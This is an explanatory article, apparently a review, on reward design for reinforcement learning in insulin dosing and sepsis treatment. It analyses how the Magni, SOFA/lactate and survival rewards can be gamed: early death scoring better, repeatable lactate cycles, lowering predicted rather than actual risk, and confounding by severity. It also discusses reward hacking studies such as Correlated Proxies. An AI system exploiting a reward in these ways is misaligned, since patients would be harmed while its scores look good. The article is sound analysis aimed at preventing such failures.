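Some printed versions of the 2007 formula also contain errors that would matter to anyone who copied them into code. Fox and colleagues print the first constant as 3.35506 and place the bracket so that it multiplies only the logarithm term. As printed, the formula has its minimum at about 3 mg/dL, a fatal level, and gives every in-range reading a penalty of at least 550. The study reports median risks below 10, so its code cannot have used this version. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* repeats 3.35506 and leaves a bracket unclosed.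 *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also repeats the constant, and gives the unit as mmol/L, which would move the safest glucose to about 2,500 mg/dL. The wrong constant alone does little harm, because it shrinks every penalty by the same 11%, but the wrong bracket or unit would make the reward favor dangerous glucose levels. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) prints the constants and brackets correctly.

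### When an early death scores better

A Magni reward is never above zero, and in practice it is slightly negative at every reading. A simulated episode ends when glucose reaches a level that no patient would survive, which Fox and colleagues set at below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. After that there are no more readings and so no more penalties.

Suppose a policy keeps the average risk at 6.5 for ten days. With a reading every five minutes, that makes 2,880 readings and a total reward of about −18,700. Now suppose that a huge dose brings glucose steadily down from 140 to 10 over two hours, killing the patient and ending the episode. The 24 readings on the way down give a total reward of about −1,600. If the program simply adds up its rewards, the fatal dose scores about 17,000 points higher than ten days of good control.

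Discounting weakens the incentive to overdose but doesn't reliably remove it. The study's discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a policy with an average risk of 6.5 has a return of about −6.5 / (1 − 0.99), or −650, however long it runs. The overdose has a discounted return of about −1,300, so good control is now the better choice. But a program that is still learning controls glucose poorly. If its average risk is 30, continuing has a return of about −3,000, and the overdose is again the better choice. The incentive is strongest early in training, when the program is trying out doses.

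Fox and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting 100,000 from the reward whenever an episode ended at a dangerous glucose level. In the example, the overdose now scores about −81,000. A reading just inside the permitted limits lowers the score by at most about 400, so even the worst policy that keeps the patient alive can't score below about −40,000. On six of the virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic failure, meaning glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%.

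Fox and colleagues used a different fix when they adapted a program trained on one virtual patient to another. They dropped the penalty, which had made training less consistent, and added 100 to every reward. They considered the penalty unnecessary at this stage because the adapted programs began with policies that were already stable. Adding a constant would have no effect if every episode had the same length, but it changes the incentives a great deal when the program's doses can end the episode. Each reading with a risk under 100, which corresponds to glucose from about 36 to 570 mg/dL, now earns points. Below 36 mg/dL, each further reading still loses points, so a program that expected to stay there would still gain by ending the episode.

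### Results from the 2020 study

Fox and colleagues trained a separate program for each of the 30 virtual patients, using about 16.5 simulated years of data per patient. They tested each program on 1,000 days, in ten-day runs, and repeated the whole procedure three times. They mainly compared the programs with a PID controller, a standard feedback formula, which they tuned for each patient to minimise the same Magni risk. The table gives medians, except in the last column.

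| Controller | Meal information | Risk | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Runs with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| RL | no | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| PID | yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| RL | yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

When given meal information, reinforcement learning cut the median risk almost in half relative to the comparison method, but raised time in range by less than one percentage point. Time below 70 fell by about three points and time above 180 rose by nearly four, as one would expect when the reward penalizes a reading of 70 seven times as heavily as one of 180. Many patients would probably accept that trade, but the improvement in risk depends on how the Magni curve weights low and high readings.

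Average risk was also a poor guide to which programs were safe. Training produces many successive versions of a program, and someone has to choose which one to use. When the researchers used the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they chose the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation data, nearly a fifth still did. They reached the 0.07% rate only by first discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation, then choosing the one with the lowest average risk from the rest.

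Even extensive testing could miss the failures. Across 9,000 ten-day runs, the programs adapted from another patient failed 20 times. If the researchers had stopped after the first five sets of random conditions, which covered more than 12 years of simulated life, they would have seen no failures. These programs had no failures before training on the new patient, but the failure rate rose to 0.5% after a few rounds of training, then settled at 0.22%. Fox and colleagues suggest that the programs may have learned to dose too aggressively. All these rates are higher than they would be in real life because the virtual patients never eat something sugary when their glucose drops, as most real people would.

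### Deliberately wrong rewards

Fox and colleagues listed as a limitation that their reward did not penalize insulin use, so a program might use too much. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this problem by training programs on a proxy reward that measured glucose risk. The true reward was the expected cost to the patient, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger neural networks achieved lower risk than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and their treatment cost more. The true reward worsened gradually as network size increased, without the sudden collapses that the same study found in some of its traffic and pandemic simulations.

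It is odd to call this a failure, because the program did what most doctors would want and the experiment gives no evidence that a glucose reward harms health. The "true" reward measures the financial cost of treatment. There is a fair case for considering cost, since some people in the United States ration insulin because of its price, and a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest.

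Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the roles. Their true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. They define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, a sensible policy that exists before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Hacking has occurred if training on the proxy leads to a policy $\pi$ that does worse than the base policy by the true reward $R$:

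$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The insulin proxy passed the correlation test, and then training on it broke the connection. The true rewards were as follows (closer to zero is better):

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −599,000 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73,400 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of glucose and dose | −47,600 |
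| True reward | −43,400 |

As the third row shows, a policy can stay very close to the base policy at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, and still end up with glucose far outside the healthy range because the small reductions add up over the day. A penalty on unusual doses barely penalizes such a policy. A penalty that also counts how often the patient reaches unusual glucose levels penalizes it more. These figures use the best penalty strength the researchers found for each method, but outside a simulator nobody has the true reward to tune against.

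The errors in both experiments were deliberate, so the results don't show how often insulin researchers make such mistakes by accident. They do show that whether a reward counts as flawed depends on which goal the researchers label as the true one. In the same simulated task, one team treated health as a flawed proxy for cost, and the other did the reverse.

### Newer rewards and safety limits

Researchers still have no standard reward, as *GUIDE* (2026) acknowledges. GUIDE recommends actions to people with type 1 diabetes, and its glucose reward is highest inside the target range, falls towards the edges and becomes a penalty outside them. It scores a model's predicted readings for the next hour, so any error in the forecast is also an error in the reward. Other terms cover factors such as the time since the last meal or insulin dose, and each has an upper and a lower bound to stop a program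 from gaining too much of its score from one term.

*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) uses time outside the range, at three different prices:

$$R_t = -3\,T_{<70} - 2\,T_{>250} - T_{180\text{–}250}$$

Each $T$ is the time spent in that band during one step. This looks close to what doctors measure, but the study estimates the times from ten points interpolated between the glucose values at the start and end of the step, and the night is a single eight-hour step. If someone goes to bed at 120, falls to 45 at three in the morning and wakes at 130, all ten points lie between 120 and 130, so the reward doesn't penalize the overnight low it is meant to prevent, even if the weights are sensible.

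Learning from records adds another problem, because estimates made from those records can overstate how well a program works. In their time-slicing experiment, which also used the UVA/Padova simulator, Frost and colleagues combined the Magni function with extra penalties for extreme glucose. They reported time in range separately from the share of episodes that ended early. Only programs trained on the unsliced records improved consistently on both. For programs trained on sliced records, an estimate made from the same records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the baseline, but in the simulator these programs only matched the baseline or fell short of it.

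*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* tries to let patients steer the policy towards their own goals. The study simulated patients' preferences with formulas that scored each stretch of data from −1 to +1 for how well it fitted a goal. The method also needed a safe policy, which the researchers trained on the Magni function, so the choice of reward curve still matters.

Another approach is to treat safety as a constraint separate from the main reward. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) observes that a single reward has to balance two conflicting goals, avoiding high glucose and avoiding low glucose. It therefore defines a second reward that penalises only low glucose and uses it as a constraint when maximising the first. Checking this constraint takes a lot of data. Each of the study's graphs of how these returns vary with the dose setting needed 44,000 simulated days.

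Hard limits on doses can also hide what a controller would do without them. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, from 2026, describes a controller that plans for bad outcomes as well as average ones. It met the usual targets on average, but when the researchers disturbed the sensor readings or the delivered doses, the worst-off virtual patients still spent too much time with low glucose. In the run they analysed, the safety layer changed every dose the controller proposed, so the results reflect the limits at least as much as the objective.

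### What the simulator leaves out

The equations that Magni and colleagues published for their virtual patients cover meals, insulin, the liver, the kidneys and the delay before the sensor responds. They contain no term for exercise or illness, though exercise can lower glucose quickly and an infection can raise the need for insulin for days. A program trained only on meals has had no chance to learn about either. The virtual patients are also partly guesswork. The team started from measurements of 204 people without diabetes and adjusted them, for example by assuming that the liver releases 35% more glucose and that insulin works a third less well.

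Fox and colleagues accounted for some sensor error by adding random noise to the readings. But the tail-risk study suggests that a policy that handles ordinary noise may still fail the most vulnerable patients under a larger disturbance. Newer simulators fill some of the other gaps. The one in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers type 2 diabetes, and its virtual patients do not always follow the program's advice.

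Long-term complications are the hardest omission from the reward to fix, because the simulator runs for days and damage to the eyes and kidneys takes years. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, even a reward one day away counts for less than 6% of an immediate one. A program can take complications into account only through the penalty for each high reading, and the Magni penalties came from tuning controllers.

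Defenders of glucose rewards can argue that glucose is still a better surrogate than most. Each dose shows its effect within hours, so a program can credit the right action far more often than it could in sepsis. Closed loops that use forecasting instead of reinforcement learning have also worked in people. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm* pooled trials and found about 12.6 percentage points more time in the target range than with conventional treatment, with slightly less time low. The argument is strongest for low readings, because a glucose of 30 mg/dL is an emergency in itself, so the surrogate and the harm are nearly the same. It is much weaker for high readings, where fast feedback shows only that glucose came down. It takes longer to learn whether that helped the patient, and lowering glucose did not help in NICE-SUGAR and ACCORD, though their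 patients were different.

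## What goes wrong when sepsis treatment is rewarded for lactate and organ scores?

Sepsis has no single measurement as useful as glucose is in diabetes, so designers of sepsis rewards have combined several. One widely copied design, used by Raghu and colleagues, combines SOFA, lactate and survival. Under its weights, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate outweighs three organs going from healthy to complete failure.

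### The reward term by term

After each four-hour step that does not end the record, the program receives

$$r = -0.025\,\mathbf{1}[S' = S,\ S' > 0]\; -\; 0.125\,(S' - S)\; -\; 2\tanh(L' - L)$$

where $S$ and $L$ are the SOFA score and lactate before the step, and $S'$ and $L'$ are the values after it.

The first term subtracts 0.025 whenever the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. This penalty is the same at a score of 1 as at 20, although Raghu and colleagues wanted to penalise high scores. Over a 72-hour record it totals at most 0.43 points, which is too little to explain why the sickest patients were undertreated, a problem Riachi and colleagues partly blamed on this term.

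The second term subtracts 0.125 for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. Raghu and colleagues chose SOFA because it summarises organ failure.

The designers included lactate because it rises when low blood pressure in sepsis deprives tissues of oxygen. The largest lactate changes in the data were far bigger than the average change, so the designers used tanh to keep them from dominating the reward. Tanh is roughly equal to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points at each step.

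At the end, the program receives +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Rewards of this size helped to keep the neural network's training stable. Raghu and colleagues chose the smaller coefficients so that the intermediate rewards would not eclipse this final one. That reason covers the overall size of the intermediate rewards, but not the balance between SOFA and lactate, which is very uneven:

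| Change over one step | SOFA terms | Lactate term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA up 2, lactate down 1 | −0.25 | +1.52 | +1.27 |
| SOFA down 4, lactate up 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| SOFA steady at 8, lactate up 4 | −0.025 | −2.00 | −2.02 |

In the first row, the patient's organs are getting worse, but the program still earns a positive reward. A lactate fall of only 0.13 would cancel the penalty for the two-point rise in SOFA.

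The reward for survival is 30 points higher than the reward for death, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 to the expected reward. Ignoring discounting, a fall of 1 in lactate adds about as much as a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival. A treatment that lowered lactate by 1 but raised the risk of death by 4 percentage points would therefore increase the expected reward, provided lactate did not rise again later.

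### A cycle that earns points

Suppose a patient's lactate falls from 6 to 2 in four equal steps, then jumps back to 6. The falls earn about 1.52 points each, or 6.09 in total, while the jump loses only 2.00 because tanh caps it. After 20 hours, lactate is back where it started and the program has earned about 4.1 points before discounting, or 4.0 if SOFA stayed level and the small penalty applied. Three such cycles fit into a 72-hour record and would earn about 12 points, most of the reward for survival.

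This is calculated from the published formula, not observed in a policy. Nobody could control lactate that precisely with fluids and vasopressors. Raghu and colleagues also limited the network's estimates of future reward to between −20 and 20, which would have capped the gain the program could expect.

A more realistic problem with the cap comes from how often doctors test lactate. Researchers often fill the gaps between tests by carrying the last result forward, as Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. If lactate falls by 3 over 12 hours and doctors test it every four hours, the program earns 4.57 points. If they test only at the end, the whole fall appears in one step and the program earns 1.99 points for the same recovery. With a single test, all the credit also goes to the last treatment decision.

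### Potential-based shaping

Rewards that can be earned by going in circles are an old problem. In the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in loops. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and presented a form that avoids them.

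The designer first gives every state a number, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which might be higher for healthier patients. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When these extra rewards are added up over a patient's stay, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is zero once the stay has ended, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's condition before the first decision. Every policy gets the same adjustment, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of how actions change the state, no other form of extra reward guarantees this.

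Potential-based shaping would rule out the lactate cycle. For example, if $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is −2 times lactate, the four falls add 2 points each and the jump subtracts 8, for a total of zero. Raghu and colleagues' lactate term can't be written as a difference in potential, because such a difference depends only on the start and end of a path. Under their formula, a fall in lactate from 6 to 2 adds 2.00 points in one step but 6.09 in four. The totals differ because of the tanh function, which they had added to keep the intermediate reward small.

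Their SOFA-change term comes much closer to valid shaping. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it equals a valid shaping term plus a penalty of 0.00125 per SOFA point at each step, which is negligible next to 15. The 0.025 penalty for an unchanged score also breaks the rule. Oddly, a score that holds steady for two steps is penalized by 0.05, while one that rises by a point and falls back over the same two steps receives no net penalty.

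Shaping is a limited remedy because the theorem is about the best possible policy, which a program trained on a few thousand patient records may not find with or without shaping. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. *medR* raises this objection and drops survival from the reward, arguing that survival alone does not define good care. It keeps the difference-of-potentials form, but without a survival reward there is no original policy for the shaping to protect.

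### What lactate and SOFA measure

Even without the cycle, lactate would be an imperfect sign of recovery. Its level in the blood depends on how fast the body makes it and how fast the body clears it, mostly in the liver. Liver disease slows clearance, and a seizure raises production. Lactate can also rise during successful treatment, as returning blood flow washes it out of tissues that had been short of oxygen.

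Epinephrine, a vasopressor used to treat sepsis, also raises lactate directly, by making muscles produce more of it even when they have enough oxygen. Tan and colleagues, like others, convert epinephrine, norepinephrine and three more drugs into a single equivalent dose, so two patients can have the same recorded action when only one is receiving a drug that raises lactate. A reward for falling lactate would penalise starting epinephrine and reward stopping it, whatever happened to the patient. Treatment aimed at lowering lactate also tends to involve more fluid, as it did in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK.

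*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit on lactate instead of including it in the reward. Once lactate is within the limit, lowering it further earns no reward, though epinephrine could still raise a recovering patient's lactate above the limit.

SOFA's six ratings run from 0 to 4 and are based on blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied, platelets, bilirubin, a coma scale, creatinine or urine output, and the state of the circulation. The steps are coarse. In an example from *TECM* (2025), a platelet count can fall from 149 to 102 and still score 1, but a further fall to 99 raises the score to 2. *TECM* replaces the steps with smooth curves.

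The circulation score rises with the vasopressor dose, and smoothing does not fix this. In the original SOFA, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg without vasopressors scores 1. Norepinephrine at up to 0.1 µg/kg/min scores 3, and any higher dose scores 4, regardless of the pressure it achieves.

The woman with pneumonia, whose pressure is 58, scores 1 for circulation if untreated. If her doctors start norepinephrine at 0.08 and her pressure recovers, she scores 3 for as long as the drug runs. Raghu and colleagues' reward deducts 0.25 points for that increase. Stopping the drug too early would regain the 0.25 points, even if her pressure fell to 58 again, and the program would lose points only if her other organs or lactate later got worse.

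Although this scoring is a reasonable way to describe how sick a patient is, since doctors give high doses to patients in severe shock, it makes much less sense as a reward for choosing the dose, because the score partly measures the dose itself.

The effect is small in Raghu and colleagues' reward but large when the reward depends only on SOFA. In *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), the reward is minus the next SOFA score. A norepinephrine dose above 0.1 then makes the reward 3 points lower in every window than leaving low blood pressure untreated, unless the drug protects other organs. Without a separate penalty for death, this reward can also favour early death, as the Magni reward did. A patient with a steady score of 12 has a total reward of −216 over 18 windows, while one who dies after three windows has a total of −36.

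Both *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL* and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combine a smoothed SOFA score with a separate penalty on vasopressors to discourage needlessly aggressive use. If the smoothed score still includes the vasopressor dose, the reward penalises vasopressor use twice.

### Later versions with other weights

Some later studies kept the 2017 coefficients. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses them with the same ±15 and subtracts 10 for breaking sepsis treatment guidelines. It then divides the total by ten and clips the result to between −2 and 2. A death together with a guideline violation would come to −2.5, so clipping removes half of the penalty for the violation when the patient dies.

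*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) changed the balance between SOFA and lactate. It subtracted 0.1 times the current SOFA score and 1 for each point of increase, kept the weight of 2 on lactate, and set the final reward at ±25. A step in which SOFA rises by 2 and lactate falls by 1 earned +1.27 under the 2017 weights, but loses 1.28 under the 2022 weights if the patient starts at a SOFA of 8. A program would therefore learn to seek that step under the first set of weights and avoid it under the second. Neither study derived its weights from data on how much a SOFA point or a unit of lactate matters to patients. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) avoids fixing the relative weights at the outset by keeping changes in SOFA and lactate as separate rewards alongside 90-day mortality.

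Tan and colleagues tested a version of the reward whose first term is the tanh of the number of organs with any SOFA points. One affected organ gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and six give 1.00, so the term is almost the same for two affected organs as for six.

Papers have made errors in copying this reward, as they did with the Magni function. Wang and colleagues' printed lactate term subtracts the new reading from itself, so it is always zero. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) prints the lactate coefficient in front of the SOFA change as well, which would make each SOFA point count sixteen times as much as intended.

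### Rewarding a fall in predicted risk

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a designer can train a model to predict death and reward the program when the prediction improves. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability of death, $f$, from a patient's current measurements. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death over one step:

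$$r = \log\frac{f(o)}{1 - f(o)} - \log\frac{f(o')}{1 - f(o')}$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are the measurements before and after the step. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied little. They gave no reward for survival itself, partly because they could not reliably evaluate policies on deaths. Their best policy scored as high as 5.72, compared with 3.76 for doctors, but these scores measure reductions in predicted risk rather than lives saved.

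Log-odds also give similar rewards for very different reductions in risk. Cutting predicted risk from 20% to 10% earns 0.81 and would save ten patients in a hundred, while cutting it from 2% to 1% earns 0.70 and would save one. Peng and colleagues printed the formula with the second log-odds multiplied by $f(o')$, and Riachi and colleagues reproduce it. That version would subtract 1.1 points per step for a patient whose risk stayed at 20% and add 0.28 for one whose risk stayed at 80%. The extra factor is probably a misprint, because Peng and colleagues don't include it when they describe the reward in words.

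A program can change a patient's predicted risk of death without changing the actual risk. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) used a similar reward, and the coma scale, blood urea, bilirubin and lactate most influenced its predictor. Lighter sedation improves the coma score, dialysis removes urea, and a large volume of fluid dilutes bilirubin. Each could lower the predicted risk while the patient's chance of dying stayed the same. Conversely, the right antibiotic can lower the true risk hours before any blood test shows it.

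Predictions also depend on how doctors treated the patients in the records. Riachi and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it, because doctors had sent the patients with asthma to intensive care more often. A sepsis predictor can likewise rate a dangerous state as fairly safe because doctors usually respond to it quickly. A program that withheld treatment in that state would still receive the lower risk estimate.

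Liu and colleagues reduced the damage such errors could do. They based intermediate rewards on the change in predicted probability rather than in its log-odds, and kept a final reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Before discounting, the intermediate rewards add up to the first predicted risk minus the last, which is always between −1 and 1. The total reward is therefore positive for every patient who survives and negative for every patient who dies, however wrong the predictor is.

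### The same algorithm with different rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained their program with the final reward alone, on the same 21,189 intensive care stays, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding predicted risk to the reward. The addition cut the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. The program recommended vasopressors less often in sepsis and septic shock, though it chose higher doses slightly more often in sepsis without shock. It rated 64.0% of doctors' decisions as inferior, down from 69.9%. By contrast, Peng and colleagues' deep-learning policy chose the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor 3.8 times as often as doctors did. They attributed this more to the neural network than to the reward. The two studies differed in both algorithm and reward, so comparing them can't show which was responsible.

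*medR* compared three hand-written rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients. Among survivors, the program matched the doctors' choice 25.4% of the time when rewarded only for survival, and 27.5% of the time with either a reward based on SOFA alone or one that combined SOFA and survival. This suggests that adding a survival reward to the SOFA reward barely changed how closely the program followed doctors, though agreement with doctors is weak evidence of treatment quality.

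Tan and colleagues used one algorithm with four rewards on 25,370 stays. Adding SOFA and lactate to a survival reward made it follow recovery less closely. The total reward had a correlation of 0.30 with days free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.38 for survival alone. For both policies, patients whose doctors departed further from the recommendations died more often, and the association was almost equally strong. Doctors' doses were more closely tied to agreement with a fourth policy, whose reward a language model had helped derive from discharge summaries. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the survival-based rewards led to more aggressive treatment, but sicker patients receive higher doses under any policy, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

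## Why can a reward for survival also mislead?

Rewarding survival alone avoids most of these difficulties, because there are no weights to balance and no lactate cycle or risk predictor for a policy to exploit. Riachi and colleagues consider yes-or-no survival rewards simpler than SOFA-based ones and less prone to misspecification, though harder to learn from. The AI Clinician used a reward of this kind and is the best argument for keeping a clinical reward simple. It still drew heavy criticism, but much of that concerns the patient records rather than the reward.

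### The AI Clinician

The developers trained the program on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, using 80% to learn policies and the rest to choose between them. They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Each record covered up to 72 hours. The only reward came at the end of each record and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not.

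The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised that to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, which the developers took as support for starting low-dose vasopressors early. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that trials have not settled whether early fluids should be generous or sparing. The advice to give less fluid is therefore at least plausible.

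A program rewarded only for survival also gets no reward for giving extra fluid just to improve blood pressure or urine output. Komorowski and colleagues say doctors often do this, and that it does some harm to the organs later.

### Survival until when?

Among the MIMIC-III patients, 7.4% died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. About three in five of those who died within 90 days had therefore left intensive care alive. A reward for surviving intensive care would assign +100 to nearly 2,000 patients who were dead by day 90.

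Researchers have used all of these definitions and others. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) penalised only deaths within 48 hours of the final step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) replaced hospital survival with 90-day survival because some patients who are unlikely to live choose to go home. A program that only sets doses cannot send anyone home, but a hospital-survival reward would still count patients who died at home as survivors, and so favour whatever treatment they had received. The AI Clinician's developers switched from 90-day survival to hospital survival for the test hospitals, which had no 90-day data.

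Each of these rewards scores a patient who returns to work the same as one who never regains consciousness, and none accounts for what the patient wanted. The AI Clinician's developers dealt with part of this problem by excluding patients whose doctors seemed to have withdrawn treatment, since survival was no longer the aim. They identified these as patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record and died within the next 24 hours. Because this rule keeps patients who came off vasopressors at the same point and lived, it could make stopping the drug look safer than it is. In a later study by the same group, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the exclusion missed some dying patients with untreated low blood pressure, whose data distorted what the program learned.

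The discount factor also affects how much each death counts. The developers chose 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. At that value, the penalty is about 83 points for a death at step 20 and about 96 for one at step 5. But the AI Clinician receives its reward when the record ends, which may be long before the patient dies. The penalty is therefore larger for a patient whose record ends after five steps and who dies at home on day 80 (about 96 points) than for one who dies in intensive care at step 18 (about 84).

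For a patient who will die either way, extending the record from 5 steps to 20, or 60 more hours of intensive care, increases the reward by about 13 points. Raising another patient's chance of survival at step 5 by seven percentage points increases it by the same amount. Whether the extra hours are good for a dying person depends on the person, and the reward doesn't account for that.

Steeper discounting makes the length of stay matter far more. Gottesman and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 in their 2018 study and gave a rough formula for a policy's value, where $m$ is mortality and $\bar T$ the average number of steps:

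$$V \approx \gamma^{\bar T}(100 - 200m)$$

With 21% mortality and an average stay of 13 steps, the doctors' policy has a value of about 30. Shortening the average stay to seven steps would raise this to about 40, as much as halving mortality would. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same shortening would add less value than a drop of two percentage points in mortality. The discount factor therefore determines how many additional deaths shorter stays can offset in the total reward.

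### Confounding by severity

Even if a reward matches the patient's interests exactly, the program can learn to withhold a treatment that works.

Imagine that one state contains 120 patients, because their recorded measurements look alike. In fact 80 are moderately ill and 40 severely ill. Treatment lowers mortality from 25% to 20% in the moderate group and from 75% to 60% in the severe group. Doctors can see who is sicker, so they treat 38 of the severe patients and only 10 of the moderate ones. The expected results are:

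| | Moderate | Severe | Deaths in both groups | Mortality in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2 deaths among 10 | 22.8 deaths among 38 | 24.8 among 48 | 52% |
| Untreated | 17.5 deaths among 70 | 1.5 deaths among 2 | 19 among 72 | 26% |

The program has no access to the two middle columns. With rewards of ±100, treatment averages about −3 and no treatment about +47, so the program learns to treat nobody. It predicts about 32 deaths among the 120 patients, but 50 would die, compared with about 44 under the doctors' decisions and 40 if everyone were treated.

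This is confounding by severity: sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often. If $D$ is death, $s$ the state, $a$ the treatment and $u$ the severity that the state leaves out, the program estimates

$$P(D \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(D \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s, a)$$

but the effect of giving $a$ to everyone in the state is

$$P(D \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(D \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s)$$

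The two quantities differ only in the last factor. Severe patients make up 79% of the treated group but 33% of all patients in the state. More records of the same kind would not help, because the program would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

Checking that the model fits the data would not reveal the problem either. In response to a complaint that they had not shown such a check, Komorowski and colleagues reported simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. A model of the imaginary state would pass the same test, since it reproduces the doctors' 44 deaths exactly. Its predictions are wrong only for a policy that treats different patients than the doctors did.

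Liu and colleagues found this problem in real sepsis records. When they grouped patients by their raw measurements, people in septic shock often shared a state with people who were not, and doctors had given the two groups very different vasopressor doses. The doctors were evidently acting on something the states did not capture. Liu and colleagues concluded that such mixed states bias a program against high doses of both treatments. To fix this, they gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, shock and death before grouping the patients. They also included the previous 12 hours of treatment, because two patients with the same blood pressure are in very different condition if only one is on a vasopressor. Within the new states, doctors' doses for patients with and without shock differed much less.

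Regrouping can only use information that somebody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which electronic records don't capture. A program may calculate that a patient needs more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says unrecorded information probably influenced treatment in the MIMIC-III sepsis data, and calculates bounds on a policy's value instead of relying on a single estimate. In another medical dataset, *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) found that uncertainty from hidden factors was generally highest for the sickest patients. Standard offline methods learned worse policies as the hidden factors grew stronger.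 Neither approach can prove that the records include every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can, so researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge.

### Treatments that doctors rarely tried

Gottesman and colleagues saw minimal treatment recommended for the sickest patients. This has a related but separate cause, the lack of untreated patients to compare them with. The same recommendation would arise even if every patient in a state were equally ill. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that rare treatments can have high but noisy estimated values.

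Suppose severe patients have a 60% chance of dying whatever doctors do. Hundreds receive the usual treatment, so its estimated mortality is close to 60%. Each of 20 unusual treatments goes to a different group of five patients. The chance that at most one patient dies is about 9% for any one group, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 groups is 84%. A program that picks the treatment with the best record will therefore usually pick one whose apparent mortality is 20% or less because of luck.

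To guard against this, the AI Clinician's developers excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. Komorowski and colleagues also offered as reassurance that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended one. In the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, the program recommended something doctors had done at most 5% of the time.

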